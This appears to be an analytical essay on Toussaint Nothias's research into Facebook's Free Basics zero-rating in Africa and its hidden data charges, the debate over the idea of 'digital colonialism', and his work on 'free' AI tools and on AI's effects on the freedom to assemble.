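By 2022 Nothias had turned from studying where the service was available to studying what people saw on it. Discover, which Facebook introduced in 2020, promised free access to any website with data-heavy images and video removed. In *The visual features of Facebook's "free" access*, Nothias argues that removing them affects journalism in the same way as decisions about which posts to delete. He calls this "form moderation", a term he borrows from Lucy Pei, Benedict Olgado and Roderic Crooks, who tested Discover in the Philippines. In their tests, Facebook's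 own site kept its features, but most other sites turned into rows of grey boxes. Yahoo was unusable because users had to pay to see the image in its security check.

The rules also favour bigger news organisations. In Myanmar, the news site 7Day Daily joined Free Basics, while other local outlets that Facebook approached lacked the skills to maintain a low-data version. Everything on the landing page appears in Facebook's colours and typeface, which makes newspapers look like part of Facebook. Nothias doesn't test whether readers trust or remember a newspaper less as a result.

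News sites in Zambia posted whole articles on Facebook so that readers wouldn't have to pay to follow a link. Nothias presents this as an effect of free access, but his source, Willems, attributes it to the paid bundles. The incentive is much the same either way, but the example supports her argument better than his. His article lacks evidence of how zero-rating affects news, though he had a paper in progress on this in several African countries.

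### Users who paid for the free version

In January 2022 The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet, But People Got Charged Anyway* revealed internal documents about what Facebook called "leakage", in which people who thought they were in free mode used up paid data. The money went to the mobile operators. About 83% of the estimated charges came from videos that Facebook's software should have removed or flagged. One Pakistani teacher, who spent 500 to 600 rupees a month on data, found about 100 rupees in such charges over four weeks.

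Facebook estimated that the charges had reached $7.8 million a month by July 2021, up from $1.3 million a year earlier. Nothias told NYU that this came to "nearly $100 million in a single year", which is too high. He seems to have multiplied the July 2021 figure by 12, although the monthly charges had been rising all year. If they rose steadily, the year's total was about $55 million.

Even that sum is adjusted for purchasing power, which raises it because a dollar buys more in Pakistan than in America. Without the adjustment, Meta, Facebook's parent company, put the final monthly figure at a little over $3 million, which suggests a total just above $20 million for the year. The estimate didn't come from operators' bills, so all these numbers are rough, but they are still large for people who chose the service because they had little money.

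The report contains less about Africa than Nothias's use of it implies. The largest charges were in Pakistan, Indonesia and the Philippines. A Meta spokesman quoted in Communications Today said the affected product was Text-Only Facebook, which is closely related to Free Basics. The most troubling detail about Africa is that Facebook was helping the operator MTN in Nigeria show data "loans" (use now, pay later) to as many people as possible inside the free app. Meta told The Record (*Meta’s free mode came with a cost, report says*) that it had largely fixed the problem with its warnings about charges.

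Billing errors also affect services other than Facebook's. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) found that several operators wrongly billed customers for a substantial amount of zero-rated traffic, in tests that included roaming within the EU. The researchers confirmed some results by putting SIM cards in phones and watching the balance. A similar test in African countries would show whether operators charge users for traffic that should be free, which a VPN can't show.

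### What is left of Free Basics, and the book

Meta has closed much of the organisation around the service. In 2022 it ended Express Wi-Fi, its low-cost hotspot programme, according to TechCabal's *Meta quietly shuts down its low-cost internet program across Africa* (2022). Techdirt's *Facebook Backs Away From Broadband After Years Of Clumsy Global Controversy* reported that Meta shut its whole connectivity division later that year.

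It is unclear how many countries still have Free Basics itself. The Human Rights Research Center's *The Cost of Meta's Free Basics* (2026) puts the number at more than 55 worldwide but gives no source. It also says that Bolivia and several other countries banned the service, but The Outline, whose reporting it relies on, reported that the service quietly ended there. For Africa, the best guide is still Nothias's count from 2019.

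Free access continues under other names. In December 2026 the South African operator Telkom introduced Instagram Basic Mode, which gives customers 30 MB a day after their data runs out. Mogotlane explains that they can browse and send messages, but posting and automatic video playback still cost money, and a banner in the app offers them a data bundle. Zuckerberg described the same sales method in 2014. But the new allowance covers only Instagram, while Free Basics included Wikipedia and health sites.

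Nothias is finishing a book that, according to CASBS, will argue that Internet.org and Free Basics were central to making Facebook the main way a large share of the world's people get online. CASBS gives no title or publisher. The book will also cover privacy risks, hidden costs to users and regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. The discussion of regulatory capture would be new, because "Access granted" described missing rules more than captured regulators. The claim that Free Basics was central is also much stronger than anything in that article. To support it, Nothias will need usage figures for each country and a way to separate the effect of Free Basics from the effects of cheap bundles, cheap phones and Facebook Lite.

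## What does he mean by digital colonialism, and what does he say about AI?

Nothias uses "digital colonialism" to mean a worldwide system in which a few powerful actors profit from people who depend on their technology, and present this as help. Free Basics is the standard example. He treats AI largely as the same companies' next product, and asks what its users lose and how it affects people's freedom to gather.

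### What the definition covers

Nothias (2025) set out the idea in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, published in the *Journal of Communication*. The following year, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reviewed 51 academic works on the subject in *Colonialismo digital*, which reproduces his definition in Spanish. Under that definition, a handful of key actors operate worldwide through digital technologies and hold a very unequal share of power. They extract profits, data, labour and natural resources. They keep people dependent on their products while repeating, speeding up or even creating forms of violence. They also impose their own cultural norms and values, in the name of progress and benevolent aid.

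Free Basics fits the parts about data, dependence and benevolent aid very well, but it has little to do with natural resources or violence. Content moderators in the Philippines are a better example for labour. Goethe-Institut's *Decolonise the Internet* describes how they search social networks for violent videos all day without psychological support.

The Spanish review cites another example from Nothias's article. In 2024 Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant worked in none of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, so a Kiswahili speaker had to address the phone in English or another foreign language. The example illustrates dependence on products designed elsewhere well, but the count must leave out Arabic, which Siri and Google's assistant do support and which well over 100 million Africans speak. In his thesis, Nothias had objected to journalists treating North Africa as if it were not part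 of Africa.

The article also contains a typology of digital colonialism with six core features, which the abstract mentions but doesn't list. The features can't be inferred from the definition, because readers could divide it into different numbers of parts.

### Did activists get there first?

Nothias starts by observing that scholars in communication, law, computer science, anthropology and sociology all began comparing technology companies with colonial powers at about the same time, using terms such as data colonialism, tech colonialism and algorithmic colonization. He attributes this to important historical precedents for the comparison and to digital rights activists from the Global South, who had spent about a decade developing and popularising it. He told NYU that in many ways the activists "inspired the current wave of critical scholarship".

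Writers in different fields seem to have reached similar ideas independently. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) recall that they kept finding such writers after their own book came out in 2019, and that researchers in those fields had not talked to each other much.

Their history of the idea gives dates to check against his argument. Computing researchers were writing about "postcolonial computing" in 2010, and scholars proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016. Global Voices, a network of writers and activists, used "digital colonialism" in a 2017 project on Facebook's free internet service. Renata Avila, a Guatemalan activist and human rights lawyer, published an article on digital colonialism in 2018. She calls it a "quasi imperial power structure". Most of the academic work came later. The 51 works in the Spanish review all date from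 2015 to 2025, and their number grew most after the pandemic began.

Activists were therefore using the idea before most scholars, though not before the earliest ones. Couldry and Mejias began their work in January 2016, too early to have taken it from the Global Voices project. But the dispute over Free Basics was then at its height in India, where people saw the app as a "digital colonial project", according to Al Jazeera Journalism Review.

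Activists and scholars may have reacted separately to the same companies, so whichever group came first did not necessarily influence the other. The historian Quinn Slobodian gives a similar account in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He writes that after Edward Snowden revealed Silicon Valley's part in mass surveillance in 2013, critics first described technology companies in terms of mind control and only later in terms of empire. Citations, or scholars' own accounts of where they got the idea, would be the best evidence for Nothias's explanation.

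He makes a stronger case that people outside universities help to produce knowledge, and that a history of the idea should include them. When the Spanish review left out reports, newsletters and anything else without peer review or an academic publisher, researchers based in richer countries had led 36 of the 51 works that remained. The review acknowledges this gap.

According to the review, Nothias traced the term "digital colonialism" to Roberto Casati, who used it in a 2013 book for the belief that any activity that can be made digital should be. The reviewers consider this a poor starting point, because Casati wasn't writing about rich countries' power over poor ones. They prefer two studies from 2000 and 2002. The later one, on women in Senegal, examined whether the internet would change existing inequalities or reproduce them, and built on Thomas McPhail's 1981 book *Electronic Colonialism*.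 The disagreement may be small, since Casati supplied the term even though these other writers were closer to the idea.

### What activists propose

Nothias also made his case to general readers in an essay for *Boston Review*. Just Tech's *How to Fight Digital Colonialism* summarizes the essay in one sentence that credits activists in the Global South with "pointing the way to a more just digital future" but names no remedies.

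Other activist writing is more specific. Global Voices' *At what cost are we bridging Africa’s digital divide?* (2025) recommends community-owned networks, open-source technology and internet access in indigenous languages. These proposals address different kinds of dependence. For example, a village that runs its own network relies less on Airtel, but its residents may well still use Facebook.

### Is it really colonialism?

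Couldry and Mejias mean the comparison with colonialism literally. They argue that companies that collect data are seizing a resource on a par with the land European empires took, and that this begins a new phase of colonialism. Because everyone's life can produce data, this seizure can happen in London as well as Lusaka, though they expect the worst effects where European powers once ruled. They distinguish their view from the more modest idea that old colonial relations still influence how capitalism develops, and give Nothias's research on Free Basics as an example of that idea.

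His definition doesn't make clear which version he holds. It covers labour and minerals as well as data, but doesn't mention former colonies. In the NYU interview, however, he says that the legacy of colonial power shapes the companies' "entire playbook", from their leaders' talk of benevolence to the way their products work.

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo sort the academic literature by this question. Some writers use colonialism as a metaphor for what companies do to their users. Others describe a new colonial age in which companies have replaced empires, and even Spain can become a colony. A third group studies how technology extends rich countries' power over the places they used to rule. The reviewers would reserve the term "digital colonialism" for the third group's work, which they illustrate with Nothias's example of the voice assistants. They suggest "data extractivism"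 for the metaphor and "digital coloniality" for the new colonial age.

Their wish to restrict the word is understandable. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (Komninos, Vonitsanos and Sioutas, 2026) applies the idea of data colonialism to a character who wants to change music-streaming services but can't take his listening profile with him. Another character can't inspect the credit score that banks use to judge him, and Komninos and his colleagues blame "the colonizer's code". Both men have a fair complaint, but they would have it even if no European country had ever owned a colony.

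In 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli objected that loose uses of the word ignored the history of colonialism and treated people in formerly colonised countries as mere victims. The complaint about victims doesn't apply to Nothias, who gives activists from those countries a leading part in his history.

Two other scholars, Segura and Waisbord, objected that technology companies don't use brutal physical violence. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial powers also ruled by other means, such as law and supposedly scientific data collection. They define colonialism by a few people's claim to the world's resources. This answers the objection, but without violence as a requirement, the concept is wide enough to include many monopolies.

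Slobodian is harder to answer, because he accepts much of what the critics say about the companies. Corporations have long had power over poorer countries, and he thinks that calling this an empire "adds little analytically". He also thinks the critics oversimplify how empires worked, since empires ruled through local middlemen and traded as well as plundered. More than half of Americans have money in technology shares, often through a pension, so many users profit from the system said to be colonising them.

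The point about pensions counts against Couldry and Mejias more than Nothias, because few Free Basics users in Zambia have American retirement accounts. But the point about middlemen fits Nothias's own findings well. Facebook relied on mobile operators to carry Free Basics and on a South African non-profit to help supply its content. One of those operators, Airtel, belongs to an Indian group, and it was spreading Free Basics in several other former British colonies even after India's regulator had stopped the service there. A definition that concentrates on "a handful of key actors" can easily miss partners like these.

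The best reply to Slobodian is that colonial history explains some things that corporate size doesn't. Couldry and Mejias think it explains why people take Facebook and Google seriously when the companies present themselves as natural providers of connection in Africa and Asia. In a review of their later book, quoted by Berkman Klein Center (2025), Chinmayi Arun credits them with showing that "the legacy of colonialism means that harms are unevenly distributed".

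In a more concrete case from the Spanish review, Olufunmilayo Arewa argues that colonial law left countries such as Nigeria relying on poorly adapted copies of foreign rules. If this helps explain why so few African countries had data protection laws when Free Basics arrived, then colonial history is relevant to the Free Basics case. But neither of the reasons Nothias gave in "Access granted" for the lack of opposition depends on colonialism.

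Slobodian concedes that talk of empire can mobilise people. The campaign in India partly supports this, although the campaigners also had a straightforward argument about net neutrality.

### "Free" AI and missing facts

Nothias's work on AI deals with corporate power, hidden costs, surveillance and the right to gather. Neither the NYU interview nor the publisher's description of his book on AI contains a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

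His most direct warning about AI draws on the example of zero-rating. He told NYU that technology companies are aggressively rolling out "free" generative AI tools and defending themselves in anti-monopoly cases by saying their products are free. He said Free Basics shows why "we should never conflate free of charge and free".

Free chatbots have no obvious equivalent of the mistaken data charges on Free Basics, but the comparison is stronger for competition. People can get used to a free product before they have tried anything else, and a rival that has to charge will struggle. Opponents of Free Basics made much the same argument about websites outside the app. The comparison would be closer still if an African mobile operator zero-rated one chatbot and charged for the data that the others use.

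After his VPN checks, he also proposed independent sources of basic facts about digital products, like the circulation and viewing figures that regulatory authorities provide for newspapers and television. His proposal is about digital technology in general, but for AI it could mean figures on how many people use a chatbot in each country and how well it handles their languages.

The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. In Britain and the United States, industry bodies and private firms produce most of the circulation and audience figures, because advertisers need them to decide what to pay. Advertisers have much less use for a list of countries with Free Basics, so governments would probably have to require companies to publish one.

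### AI and the freedom to gather

In *AI and Assembly*, Nothias and Bernholz (2025) ask how AI and the mass data collection behind it affect people's ability to gather for protests, rallies and community meetings. They also ask who takes part by choice and who by coercion. They edited the book, which is free online, and wrote its introduction together.

They chose the subject because, according to Stanford PACS, research on the internet and democracy had concentrated on speech, including misinformation, content moderation and polarization, and had paid much less attention to how people find and mobilise one another. The distinction matters because a government can leave every critical post online and still discourage a protest by using face recognition to identify everyone who turns up. SSIR's *What’s Next for Digital Civil Society?* (2025) announced a May 2025 talk in which Bernholz and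 Nothias also planned to discuss worship and the work of nonprofits.

The publisher's description names three threats: surveillance by authoritarian governments, AI that amplifies social biases, and AI that clusters people without their consent. The third is the most unusual. Software might, for example, put a woman in the same risk category as hundreds of strangers because their phones passed through the same square.

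This stretches the meaning of assembly a long way. The people in such a category have never met and may not know it exists, so a right to gather doesn't obviously help them. Laws on privacy or discrimination seem to fit better, unless the police treat the category as evidence of a real group.

Michael Hamilton's chapter *Illusions of Agency* (2025) considers online assemblies that people join intentionally but in which some participants are chatbots. It also considers the use of AI for "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support. An official who receives 10,000 messages from a campaign may want to know how many people are behind it, and so may the campaign's genuine members. Hamilton argues that the law on assembly has never properly dealt with such questions.

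The contributors also describe people who organise in response to AI. Communities in the United States audit algorithms, and human rights activists in East Africa call for the protection of biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. In London, rideshare drivers campaign for fair pay. They work alone, but they share a grievance about the app that manages much of their work. Slobodian has doubts about the language of empire, but he too sees promise in gig workers who find each other online and begin to work out how to deal with the platforms.
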